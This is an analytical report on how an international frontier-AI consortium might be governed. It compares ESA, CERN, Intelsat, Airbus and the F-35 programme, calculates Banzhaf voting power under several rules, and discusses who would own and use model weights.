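The board would appoint the executive director and decide on major steps in scaling up and releasing models, but would stay out of daily operations. The plan cites ESA as a good example of this division. The executive director could hire, dismiss and overrule the other four directors, but could not add layers of management without the board's permission. Two boards of outside experts would advise the governments and carry out audits.

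The research would be modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Such agencies hire programme directors for a limited time and give them a budget and wide freedom to choose whom to fund. Each director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before experts. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years. Most could fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, but sensitive work would stay with in-house teams at a secure site. This would let many countries host some of the research without giving each one access to the most dangerous parts.

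Membership would have two tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. Expansion and other strategic decisions could require two supermajorities, one of all full members and one of the founders. The founders would keep this power even if later members paid more, so a large country might want the rule changed before it joined.

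### Would the largest payer accept one vote?

ESA's experience with Germany suggests that a country may have reason to pay for much of a project even if it gets the same vote as everyone else. This partly answers the main objection to CERN's and ESA's rules, which is that equal votes give large contributors little reason to join. Germany increased its commitment to ESA from €3.48 billion in 2022 to €5.07 billion in 2025, Payload reports, without gaining any votes in the Council. But it chooses which optional programmes to fund, and its companies can expect contracts roughly in line with what it pays.

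Neither organisation has a member as dominant as the US would be in AI. The American economy is larger than the other six G7 economies combined, so a contribution scale based on national income would make the US pay more than half the cost of a G7 consortium. ESA's 25% cap on contributions would make it easier for the US to accept having only one vote, but the other six countries would have to pay the remaining 75%.

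The US is not a member of CERN or ESA, but this is weak evidence of how it views equal votes, because both conventions describe cooperation among European states. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on conversations with language models, offers some evidence from other bodies. It concludes that weighted voting makes it easier to recruit powerful states. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, refused to adopt weighted votes and failed to get the US to join.

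The same review gives examples of the US accepting less. In ITER, the international fusion project, votes are weighted by contribution. The EU has about 45% of the votes, and no other member, including the US, has more than about 10%. But many ITER decisions require unanimity, as they do at NATO. This suggests that the US may care more about being able to block decisions than about its share of the votes. ESA's requirement for a unanimous vote on core funding would give the US a veto over the core budget, but not over the choice of a director-general or most other questions.

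Delays seem to come more from unanimity rules than from equal votes, which critics also expect to slow decisions down. CERN's convention needed ratification by seven countries, which had to include Switzerland, the host, and account for at least 75% of contributions. It took effect 15 months after it opened for signature. ESA's convention needed ratification by all ten of the countries it named, which took more than five years. The treaties of its two predecessors remained in force in the meantime. Forethought also cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations thought that consensus rules made those organisations worse at solving problems.

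ESA's funding meetings would be too infrequent for frontier AI, because training costs are rising so quickly. Ministers met in 2022 and 2025, and their next regular meeting is due in 2028. ESA does plan an extra ministerial meeting before then to adjust to changes in its international partnerships, and its Council can accept a new optional programme at any time. An AI consortium could meet every few months and decide by simple majority, but its members would still need their parliaments to approve the money.

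## What changes if the consortium is a company, as Airbus is?

In a company, the member governments would hold shares instead of seats on a council, and a board of directors would decide what to build and how much to spend. Governments could still influence the company, but only as shareholders, lenders, customers or regulators. Airbus is a useful case because its governments began with a much more direct role and gave most of it up.

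### From partnership to company

The French and German manufacturers that started Airbus in 1970 formed an economic interest grouping, a type of partnership that France had introduced three years earlier for companies that wanted to cooperate without merging. A grouping needs no capital of its own, and each member is liable for all of the grouping's debts. The Airbus grouping coordinated the work, sold the aircraft and supported the airlines, while the partners kept their own factories, staff and accounts. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, the French and German partners each had a 37.9% share, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%.

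The partners were also the grouping's main suppliers, so they had a reason to keep their costs secret. Each charged Airbus a negotiated price for the parts it made and kept the difference if it could make them for less. The managers in Toulouse therefore did not know what an aircraft cost to build, and they could not easily move work to a cheaper factory, because the partner losing the work would be one of Airbus's owners. In 1997 the partners agreed to replace the partnership with a single company by 1999, but they did not finish until 2001.

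A consortium of national AI laboratories could have the same problem. If each laboratory ran part of the training on its own chips and billed the others for it, the others would have trouble checking the price.

According to Airbus' *General information*, most of the merger took place in July 2000, when Aerospatiale Matra of France, DASA of Germany and CASA of Spain combined to form EADS. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, kept 20% of the airliner business until 2006. The merged company owned the factories, and its shareholders could lose no more than they had invested.

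But putting the factories under one owner did not make them work as one business. Until 2007 EADS had a French and a German chairman, and a French and a German chief executive. In 2006 Airbus found that the wiring for its largest airliner, the A380, did not fit, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software. Deliveries slipped by about two years. Even with a shareholders' agreement in place, AI laboratories that merged would still have to agree on common software and training methods.

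Governments also kept a strong hold on the company. In October 2012 EADS and BAE Systems abandoned a plan to merge because the British, French and German governments could not agree on terms. Two months later, EADS (2012) announced that it would end the pact through which its core shareholders had controlled it since 2000. Under the new rules, no shareholder or group of directors would have a veto, and at least eight of the 12 board members would be independent. Tom Enders, the chief executive, said that managers would run operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

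| | Grouping, from 1970 | Merged company, from 2000 | After the 2013 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the factories | Each partner | The company | The company |
| Who bears the losses | The partners, without limit | Shareholders, up to what they invested | Shareholders, up to what they invested |
| Who controls management | The partners | Core shareholders, under a pact | A mostly independent board |

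The reform took power away from governments but let them keep their shares. Germany even became a larger owner. The carmaker Daimler had held much of the German stake, and the state bank KfW bought part of it so that Germany could match France at up to 12%.

It is hard to say how much the changes improved the business. Airbus delivered 793 airliners in 2025 and had orders for another 8,754, about 11 years of work at that rate, according to Airbus' *793 commercial aircraft delivered* (2026). However, Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, only two years after the merger was complete, and mainly with models that the old grouping had launched. The grouping was opaque and slow, but it could build competitive aircraft.

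### What France, Germany and Spain still hold

In June 2026 the French state owned 10.83% of Airbus, the German state 10.82% and the Spanish state 4.08%, according to Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG*, a page of market data. Together these stakes came to 25.7% and were worth about €43 billion.

No other investor can build a stake that large. Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association (Post-Conversion)* (2015) limits any shareholder, or any group of shareholders acting together, to 15%. Anyone who goes over the limit receives a notice to sell the excess shares, which immediately lose their votes and dividends. A shareholder that has not complied within 14 days loses the right to vote any of its shares. The rule applies to states as well as companies, but the articles exempt some holders whose stakes predate 2 April 2013, when the new rules took effect. The three states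 need such an exemption because together they are well over the limit.

The states also coordinate their votes. On the day the new rules took effect, the French state held 125 million shares but reported 243.6 million votes, according to AFM's *The French Government*, an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register. This is probably because Dutch rules count together the votes of shareholders who have agreed on a common voting policy. In the 2012 deal, the three governments promised that they would all vote against changes to certain governance rules if any one of them asked.

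Even without a veto, the states can use their 25.7% of the shares to block any proposal that needs two-thirds of the votes cast, whenever the holders of less than 77% of all shares take part. They can't use this to make the company build anything, but they may be able to stop other shareholders from changing the rules.

The 2012 deal gave sensitive military assets separate protection by placing them in subsidiaries called "national defence companies". France and Germany each have the right to approve three outside directors of these subsidiaries. Two of each government's three also sit on the main board, so up to four of the board's 12 members need approval from one of the two governments. A majority of the main board and two-thirds of the executive committee must be EU nationals.

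An AI company could copy Airbus's rules on nationality and directors fairly easily, but separating its sensitive assets would be harder. Airbus can put a missile programme in a subsidiary and keep airliners outside it. An AI company can't divide a model's weights that way, so a member government might want to approve the directors of the whole company.

The 15% limit would be a bigger obstacle for a consortium that included the United States. Under MacAskill's proposal for an AGI project, the US would hold 52%. If the project adopted Airbus's limit, the US would have to sell most of its stake or, as the European states did, negotiate an exemption.

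### How governments influence a company they don't run

Airbus has its legal seat in Amsterdam, and Dutch law requires directors to act in the interests of the company and its business, even if a particular shareholder supported their appointment. All shareholders vote on who sits on the board. In April 2026 they renewed three directors' terms for three years (Airbus, *All resolutions approved by shareholders at 2026 AGM*, 2026). A government that disliked a decision would need to persuade the board or other shareholders, since even the three states together have far less than half of the votes.

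Profit therefore strongly influences what Airbus builds. In 2019 the company decided to stop making the A380 because airlines were ordering too few, even though European governments had lent money to develop it and many jobs depended on it. The directors of an AI company would have similar reasons to drop a research programme that governments valued but customers did not want. They might also want to release a model quickly if a competitor was about to release a better one.

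Governments can get around this by paying for what they want. In October 2025 Airbus, the Italian company Leonardo and the French company Thales agreed to work towards merging their space businesses. According to Airbus (2025), the new company is meant to be a partner for national space programmes, so governments would be among its most important customers. Governments can also lend money, as they did for new airliners, or regulate the product, as they do by requiring a safety certificate before an airliner can carry passengers.

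Government loans can cause trade disputes with other countries. In 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed the US to impose tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of government support for Airbus. An AI company that relied on state loans might face less risk of this, because the WTO's main subsidy rules cover goods, and developers usually sell AI as a service.

A company can also raise money without asking parliaments every few years, if investors expect a return. Airbus made a net profit of €5.2 billion in 2025 and paid its shareholders €2.4 billion, according to Airbus' *Financial Statements 2025*. About €0.6 billion of that payment would have gone to the three states. But even Airbus could not pay for the frontier AI laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose out of profits alone, because the laboratory's first three years would cost roughly twice what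 Airbus would earn in that time at its 2025 rate. A new AI company would have no profits to start with, so governments would probably have to provide much of the early money and accept the risk of losing it.

### The "Airbus for AI" proposal

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers combine their national AI projects into a "Public AI Company". Possible members include Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, but not the US. They argue that these countries together have enough talent and money, but that their companies and laboratories compete for the same funding and customers. They give the example of Mistral, whose chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in mid-2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market.

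Each country would choose a national entity to take part. This could be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new public-private partnership. The shared company would pool compute, handle pre-training (the costly first stage of training), and sell access under a single brand. The national entities would adapt the models to their own languages and run them in local data centres.

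Tan and colleagues compare the national entities to airlines. Airbus sells aircraft to airlines in each country, which own and operate them. Similarly, a Spanish or Japanese AI company would own and run a version of the shared model, and would have to guard it.

The brief does not divide shares or votes among the members. It suggests the structure could be a merger like Airbus's, a cooperative like the early Visa payment network, or a federation whose members keep most of their independence. It describes a custom arrangement as the most likely. Governments could buy shares, promise to use the company's models in public services, or give the national entities access to public data and compute. A country could also regulate its entity as a public utility, which would earn a fixed return on its data centres and have to offer everyone affordable access.

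Tan and colleagues are more cautious about openness than many supporters of public AI. They see open-source developers as important allies, but say that open source, as a way of producing software, does not by itself bring in money. They do not commit the company to publishing its weights. One suggestion is that regulators could let a utility earn a return on new investment only if it released weights or passed independent audits.

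The brief recommends keeping Airbus's pooling of national firms, government backing and focus on a product that customers want. It would drop permanent national quotas for contributions, because governments might use them to protect their own companies. It also calls for clear milestones and a plan to shut the company down if it fails. Airbus had no such plan, and its governments supported it through many years of weak sales.

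The proposed division of labour resembles the 1970 grouping more than it does today's Airbus. The national entities would remain separate organisations and work for the shared company, so they could hide their costs from one another as the aircraft makers did. Tan and colleagues recognise that spreading ownership creates conflicting incentives and recommend starting with four laboratories instead of 20. A full merger would solve more of the problem, but a government might not want to give up its only national AI company.

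AI companies also get paid differently. At the end of 2025 Airbus had about €59 billion in contract liabilities, mostly payments for aircraft and other products it had not yet delivered. These payments help to finance production. Customers of an AI service usually pay as they use it and can switch to a competitor within days. The brief notes this difference and concludes that governments will have to help mainly by supplying compute, talent and models, since they can't guarantee demand as they once could through national airlines. The advance orders from public services that it proposes therefore seem likely to help less than the Airbus comparison suggests.

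Tan and colleagues think a team of ten could build a first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing. According to Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), which announced the brief, its team was already helping partners design the first steps. A small start would test whether the laboratories can work together, but it would give little evidence of whether they can reach the frontier. The planned computing budget is about one three-thousandth of what Abecassis and colleagues estimated for the leading training run in 2025.

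### Open global investment

A government that wants a share in frontier AI could also buy into the companies that already build it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies developing AGI sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. He presents this as an option to compare with others and says he is not highly confident in it. His main example is a single American company, but the idea could also apply to several companies or to another host country.

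Foreign governments could buy shares up to a limit, perhaps 20% per country. The host government would set safety rules and could stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could put some of its data centres in other countries to make that promise harder to break.

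Bostrom's main argument against a new international organisation, including one modelled on CERN or Intelsat, is that it might take too long to set up. Governments would have to negotiate it, fund it and give it powers they might prefer to keep. Companies already exist, and courts have long experience with shareholders' rights. He also doubts that an international body could run a competitive AI project, noting that none runs a frontier AI project now.

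These objections are stronger against a global organisation than against a small group of allies. Bostrom worries about keeping secrets among staff from nearly 200 countries, but MacAskill's project would begin with nine. Intelsat's interim agreement also took less than two years, though that is still a long time in AI, and buying shares would be faster.

Bostrom also argues that broad share ownership would spread the benefits more widely than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the government project benefited all Americans equally and no one else, it would be about 0.96.

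The advantage mostly disappears when the alternative is a consortium. The nine countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 9% of the world's population. If all their citizens had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, the same as for share ownership. The real figure would be higher, because the US would hold a larger stake than its share of the population. We can infer little from this comparison about who would control the technology.

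### Would small shareholders restrain the company?

Small shareholders would probably have little influence over an AI company, and even less over the company's home government. The investment firm TCI owns 4.8% of Airbus, more than Spain does, but Spain also has political rights through a voting agreement with France and Germany that TCI is not part of. An ally that bought 5% of an American AI company would be in a position more like TCI's than Spain's, unless it also negotiated special rights.

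The shares might carry very few votes. Bostrom gives an example with three share classes, carrying one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders who already control a company have little reason to agree to that.

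American law could limit foreign shareholders further. As Bostrom notes, a US government committee that reviews foreign investment can block a purchase, cap foreign ownership, or restrict what foreign investors may vote on and learn about. The government could also forbid the company to sell its best models abroad. The allies would still own their shares and might receive dividends, but they would not have those models.

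Bostrom accepts much of this. He expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects, and thinks share ownership might only make those projects smaller or less urgent. He replies that foreigners would have even less say if the US nationalised AI or private American owners kept all the shares. He also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders, including Americans, to resist any attempt to seize the company, because they would lose money too. That resistance could protect the allies' investment, but it would do less to protect their access to the models or to make the company more careful, since shareholders can profit from a model that foreign customers are not allowed to use.

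Allies would have more leverage if the company depended on something in their own territory. Bostrom suggests that a country hosting data centres could seize them as a last resort if the US broke its promises, or that several parties could hold keys that disable important hardware. A treaty could also give governments rights that ordinary shareholders lack. But with these additions, the allies would rely on terms they had negotiated with Washington and lose some of the speed that makes buying shares attractive.

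## How much control would the US and its allies hold under each rule?

A country's share of the votes is a poor guide to its control over decisions. Depending on the voting rule, an ally with 10% of the votes might never be able to change a result, or might have as much influence as a partner that pays six times as much.

Suppose six countries form a consortium. The US pays 60% of the cost, Britain, Japan and Germany pay 10% each, and Canada and the Netherlands pay 5% each. Under weighted voting, each country has one vote for every percentage point it pays. The American share is close to the 61% the US held at Intelsat in 1964 and somewhat above the 52% in Forethought's 2026 proposal for an AGI project.

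### Counting the decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the result. It takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who showed in 1965 that some members of a county board in New York could never change the outcome, even though they had votes. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every group of members that might vote yes. Each of the six countries can be in the group or out of it, so there are 64 possible groups, including the one with nobody in it.
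2. Pick out the groups with enough support to pass a decision.
3. For each member, count the passing groups that would fail without it. In these cases the member's vote is decisive.
4. Divide each member's count by the total for all six members.

Under a simple majority of the weighted votes, the US can pass anything alone, and the other five members can pass nothing without it because they have only 40 of the 100 votes. The US belongs to 32 of the 64 possible groups of members. All 32 have a majority and would lose it without the US, so the US is decisive in every one. The allies are never decisive, so the US has 100% of the voting power with 60% of the votes.

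Intelsat's 1964 rule for important decisions required the largest member's votes plus 12.5, which comes to 72.5 here. The US therefore needs 12.5 votes from its allies. Of the 32 possible combinations of the five allies, seven have too few votes: no allies, any one ally alone, and Canada with the Netherlands. That leaves 25 groups that can pass a decision, and the US is decisive in all of them.

Britain is decisive when the allies already supporting the US have 5 or 10 votes between them. This happens in five cases: Japan alone, Germany alone, Canada alone, the Netherlands alone, or Canada and the Netherlands together. Japan and Germany are also decisive five times each. Canada is decisive three times, when exactly one of the three larger allies supports the US and the Netherlands does not. The Netherlands is also decisive three times. Adding the counts for the US (25), the three larger allies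 (15) and the two smaller ones (6) gives 46, so the US has 25/46 of the voting power.

In the summary of Forethought's proposal, major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. In the example, the US needs three allies to reach four of the six members. Any three allies have at least 20 votes, so the US and any three allies also meet the votes requirement. There are ten ways to choose three allies, five to choose four and one to choose all five, so 16 groups can pass a decision. The US is decisive in all 16. An ally is decisive only when the group has exactly four members, which happens six times for each ally. The number of decisive positions is again 46, but the US now has only 16 of them.

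CERN and ESA give each state one vote. With six members, ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority, and important ones, which need two-thirds, both require four votes. Twenty-two groups are large enough to pass a decision, of which 15 have four members, six have five and one has all six. Each member is decisive in ten of the four-member groups, so each has one-sixth of the power. Under unanimity, all six members must agree, and each again has one-sixth of the power.

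| Rule | US | Britain, Japan, Germany (each) | Canada, Netherlands (each) | Groups that can pass a decision, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of weighted votes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes | 29/40 (73%) | 3/40 (8%) | 1/40 (3%) | 29 |
| Intelsat's largest member plus 12.5 | 25/46 (54%) | 5/46 (11%) | 3/46 (7%) | 25 |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes and four of six members | 16/46 (35%) | 6/46 (13%) | 6/46 (13%) | 16 |
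| One vote each, four of six | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 22 |
| Unanimity | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 1 |

The second row shows Forethought's draft treaty, which leaves out the test on founding members. The US then needs only 6.7 votes from others, which it can get from Britain, Japan or Germany alone, or from Canada and the Netherlands together. Its share of the power is about twice as large as under the double test. Intelsat's lower threshold of 8.5 votes from other members gives the same result in this example.

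Intelsat's later cap of 40% on any member's votes would make no difference under the double test, which requires two-thirds of the votes and four members. If the consortium took 20 votes from the US and divided them equally among the allies, a decision would still need the US and any three allies, so the US would have the same 16/46 as without the cap.

### Allied influence and the ability to act

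Moving from a simple majority of weighted votes to the double test raises the allies' combined share of the power from zero to 65% and halves the number of groups that can pass a decision, from 32 to 16. Unanimity goes much further, since any one member can block a decision.

But giving the allies more influence does not always make decisions harder to pass. If each member has one vote and a decision needs four, the allies hold 83% of the power, and 22 groups of members can pass a decision, six more than under the double test. The US loses its veto under this rule, because six of the 22 groups contain only allies. It has a veto under the double test and all three weighted rules.

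Equal voting and unanimity give each member the same one-sixth share on the index, but a member's vote decides the result much more often under equal voting. The index does not show this difference because it only compares members with one another. The other five members can vote in 32 ways. With equal votes and a threshold of four, Canada decides the result in ten of those cases. Under unanimity, it does so in only one, when all the others vote yes. Canada could therefore block anything it dislikes under that rule, but would find it very hard to get anything passed.

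Forethought's review of international organisations describes a similar trade-off, based on work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach, but fewer states can be outvoted on something that harms them. According to the review, states also seem more likely to comply with decisions made by unanimity than with those made by weighted voting. In one dataset it cites, small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. An AI consortium would probably be both, so its founders may favour unanimity even though it makes decisions hardest to reach.

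One compromise is to use different rules for different decisions. The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of the votes for investment decisions but 85% to amend its rules, and the US is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment alone. An AI consortium could likewise use a simple majority for routine spending and the double test for releasing a model.

The founders would also have to decide what happens when a vote fails. This choice doesn't change the Banzhaf index, but it matters a great deal for safety. Under the double test, any three allies can block a decision. If releasing a model requires approval, three cautious allies can keep it off the market. If withdrawing a model already in use requires approval, three allies that profit from it can keep it running.

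### What the index leaves out

The Banzhaf index treats every group of countries as equally likely to form, but governments bargain before they vote. Suppose Britain, Japan and Germany agree to always vote together. Under Intelsat's rule, the US can no longer reach the threshold without them, because Canada and the Netherlands have only ten votes between them. The three gain a joint veto, and the votes of Canada and the Netherlands never change the result. The same happens under the double test. Small allies might therefore want to join such a bloc early, or ask for a rule that requires at least one of their votes.

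Shared interests can matter more than how many votes each member holds. If Canada nearly always agrees with the US, its votes help the US reach a threshold but do little to restrain it. Formal votes may also be rare. The IMF's executive board tries to work by consensus, as Intelsat's committee usually did. The threshold still matters because members know who could win a vote. But they may accept a compromise they could have blocked if they get something else in return.

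The index also assumes that members obey the result. Belfield would put an allied project's computing clusters inside the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so a US government that lost a vote might be able to keep using the machines anyway. Forethought's proposal would put only half of the computing in the US and include shared kill switches. Both measures would make it easier for the allies to enforce a decision the US disliked, without changing any member's voting power.

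### Belfield's partnership without votes

Belfield doubts that the allies would get votes. His proposed "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would include the US, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies that make chips or develop AI. He considers giving each state one vote, requiring consensus, or giving larger contributors more votes, as the IMF does, but argues that all of these risk deadlock or let the others outvote the US. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners.

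That argument is strong against equal votes and unanimity, but weaker against votes based on contributions. IMF members share about 5% of the votes equally, and their quotas determine the rest. If the six-member consortium used the same split, with payments in place of quotas, the US would still have 57.8% of the votes. It could settle ordinary business alone and the others could not outvote it, so it would not need to abolish voting. It might still refuse to give allies a say over major decisions.

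Belfield expects the allies to rely on "voice" and "exit" (the economist Albert Hirschman's terms) rather than votes. They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and withdraw if the US ignored them. The US would want their money, chips, researchers and electricity, so it would have to run the project in a way most of them could accept.

The partnership would begin with a pilot. Governments would agree on funding and sites, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before manufacturers produced it. They would use those chips to train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for larger clusters and training runs, and later bring the remaining private and national frontier projects into the partnership. At that stage, manufacturers might sell their best chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Finally, the partnership would negotiate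 monitoring agreements with rival states.

This sequence would make exit less useful over time. During the pilot, an ally that left could still buy chips and work with a private developer. Once the partnership had absorbed the other developers and had first claim on the chips, a departing ally might be unable to do either. An ally that relies on the option to leave would do best to get its guarantees in writing before then.

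### What the F-35 partners got for their money

Belfield's main comparison is with the F-35, a stealth fighter that the US developed with allied help under the name Joint Strike Fighter. The programme had three levels of partnership, and partners that contributed more got more access. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, sets out the terms for the main development phase.

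| Level | Partners and agreed contributions | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data | Development costs normally added to the aircraft's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain, $2.056 billion | 10 | Any version of the F-35 | Waived |
| II | Italy, $1.028 billion; Netherlands, $800 million | Italy 5; Netherlands 3 | Italy: the conventional and vertical-landing versions; Netherlands: the conventional version and its F-16s | Waived |
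| III | Turkey, $175 million; Australia and Canada, $150 million each; Denmark and Norway, $125 million each | 1 each | Work within the development project | Might be waived |

All eight partners could receive aircraft before outside customers, with priority based on their contributions. They could also receive a share of the charges on sales to those customers. Each had a seat on an executive committee that reviewed progress and handled disputes, but the seats did not give them an equal say over the aircraft.

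Britain had the most influence of any partner. Its staff held senior posts, helped weigh cost against performance and helped choose the main contractor. The official requirements for the aircraft included British military needs, while the five Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. Britain paid about 6% of the cost of the phase in return, short of the Pentagon's target of about 10%. None of the other partners met their targets either.

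Formal votes might have given some partners more power. The US paid 86% of the cost, so if votes had been based on payments, it could have won any simple-majority vote alone. But under Intelsat's formula it would have needed 12.5 of the partners' 13.7 votes, so Britain, Italy and the Netherlands would each have had a veto. Once the largest member's share passes 87.5%, the other members have fewer than 12.5 votes between them and nothing can pass. An AI consortium that expected the American share to rise above that level would need a different formula.

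Having less control also protected the partners from some of the costs. The estimated cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, and the US did not require them to pay any of the increase. It could not raise their contributions without their consent, although it could offer worse terms in the next phase to a partner that refused to pay its fair share. The partners still risked delays and higher aircraft prices. Britain, for example, was planning an aircraft carrier around the F-35 and could not control when the aircraft would be ready.

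The three levels applied only to development. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), a single agreement covered all the partners in the production phase, and they divided production costs based on how many aircraft they planned to buy. They also seem to have had some collective say. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), on changes to the planned number of aircraft, was in the names of the defence authorities of all nine countries, including the US.

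Britain had already shown that threatening to stay out could work. Before signing the production agreement in 2006, it insisted on "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate its aircraft independently. It signed after receiving American assurances on technology transfer, according to Defense Industry Daily. Britain was the largest foreign contributor and had not yet committed to buying aircraft, so a smaller partner might have got less. The US could also threaten to exclude partners, and it removed Turkey from the programme in 2019.

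### Two corrections to the comparison

Belfield names Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway as the allied participants. He omits Italy, the second-largest foreign contributor, which the F-35 Joint Program Office still lists as a partner. He also omits Turkey, an original partner that had left by the time he wrote.

Belfield makes a more important error in putting the initial cost of research and development at $400 billion. That is close to the Congressional Research Service's figure of $401.1 billion for both developing and buying the American F-35s, without their engines. Research and development made up only $71.3 billion of that total. The estimate for research and development has since risen to $106.6 billion, and the total for development and purchase, now including engines, to $536.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due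 to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Belfield is right that lifetime costs run into the trillions. The Pentagon's latest estimate is about $1.93 trillion, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026).

Belfield uses the F-35's $400 billion to show that an allied project could be as large as a future AI cluster costing hundreds of billions. The F-35 does show that the US will spend such sums over several decades, mostly on its own aircraft, but its partners put only about $4.5 billion in cash into the main development phase. In the six-member example, the allies would pay 40% of the total, or $40 billion towards a $100 billion cluster. Allies paying that much would probably expect more than a few staff posts and a right to be consulted.

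### Belfield's ranking of private, national and allied projects

Belfield also ranks an allied project against one run by private companies and one run by a single government. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, because more countries would be involved, and last on feasibility. Private companies come first only on feasibility, since several are already building frontier models.

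These rankings are one author's judgement, and Belfield says that AI governance researchers disagree about which kind of project would do best. The ranks do not show how large the differences are or how much each criterion should count. An allied project that ranks first on five criteria is of little use if the governments can't agree to set it up.

His reasoning on safety and misuse also conflicts with his forecast that the US would make the final decisions, since he expects an allied project to be safer partly because it would have several decision-makers. He argues that consultation would still help, because the US would have to share evidence with its allies and would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. How much it would help depends on what information the allies could see. On the F-35, staff from every partner country could use the programme's main database of unclassified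 information, but GAO found that some of its contents were open only to Americans or to members of particular teams.

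## Who would own the model weights, and who could use them?

Members of a consortium would want to use its models as well as vote on them. The consortium could give a member four different things but could reliably take back only one.

| What a member receives | What it can do | Can the consortium take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Build on them in its own work | No, once its researchers have read them |
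| Use of the model through a service | Send it questions and tasks | Yes, by closing the account |
| A copy of the weights | Run the model on its own machines, in private | Not reliably |
| The right to alter and sell the model | Adapt it and charge others to use it | It can withdraw the right, but not the altered copies |

A court could order a member to delete its copy of the weights, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed. A licence could let a member run the model but not modify it. That restriction would be hard to enforce, because modifying a model takes far less compute than training one, and a government could do it without outsiders noticing.

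Patents would help less than they do with most machines. A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for about 20 years in exchange for publishing how it works. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets because they do not want to reveal important techniques. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a consortium would need rules on who may see its technical information as well as on who owns it.

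### What the templates gave their members

Intelsat's investors each owned part of every satellite, in what the 1964 agreement called "undivided shares" (printed in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad*, 1966). Members of an AI consortium could own a model in the same way and split the profits. They couldn't split a copy of the weights, since a country either has working weights or it doesn't, but they could divide the capacity of a shared service, much as Intelsat considered members' quotas when it allotted satellite capacity.

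Under the investors' Special Agreement, reprinted by the UK Foreign Office, members and their companies could use inventions and technical data from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellite system. The agreement excluded rocket technology, which also has military uses. Forethought overstates what members received when it lists free access to all inventions and technical information among the benefits of membership. In an AI consortium, the same rule would let a Canadian company use the joint training methods to improve the joint model, but not to build a competing one.

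The permanent terms, set out in Intelsat's Operating Agreement of 1971, were more flexible. Contractors normally kept ownership of what they invented, but members could use the inventions free of charge with Intelsat's satellites and ground stations, and for other purposes if they agreed fair terms with the owner. If an AI consortium hired OpenAI or Google DeepMind on these terms, the company would own the model and the governments would have licences.

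American export rules limited how much other technology the allies could get. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) allowed agencies to deny arms and other export licences for satellite technology to countries that would use it in ways inconsistent with a single global system. The policy exempted the data that the 1964 agreement required members to share, but the US could still refuse the allies complete satellites, production techniques and launches. France and Germany had to accept limits on commercial use to get an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, which helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket, Ariane.

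The CERN convention requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. If weights counted as results, an AI consortium with this rule would have to release the weights of every model to everyone, including its rivals. It could publish its safety research and make an exception for weights. It would probably need another exception for training methods, because a rival with enough compute could use them to build a similar model.

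Contractors normally own the technology they develop for ESA, while the agency and the states paying for the programme get rights to use it. But if ESA owns the technology, all its member states can use it for their own purposes free of charge, according to the ESA convention in the United Nations Treaty Series.

This would cause a problem for an optional training run. In the earlier example, seven of 12 members paid €6 billion for a model. If the consortium owned it and the weights counted as technical data, the five that paid nothing could claim a free copy. The participants could prevent this in the programme's own rules, which is where ESA sets some of its intellectual property terms.

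Ownership also affects who controls exports. According to ESA's *ESA and technology transfer outside Member States*, the agency can veto a transfer outside its member states only if it owns the technology. If a contractor owns it, ESA can only make a recommendation to the national authority that licenses exports. So if an American company owned the consortium's model, the US government could stop the weights from leaving the country even if the other members had voted to share them.

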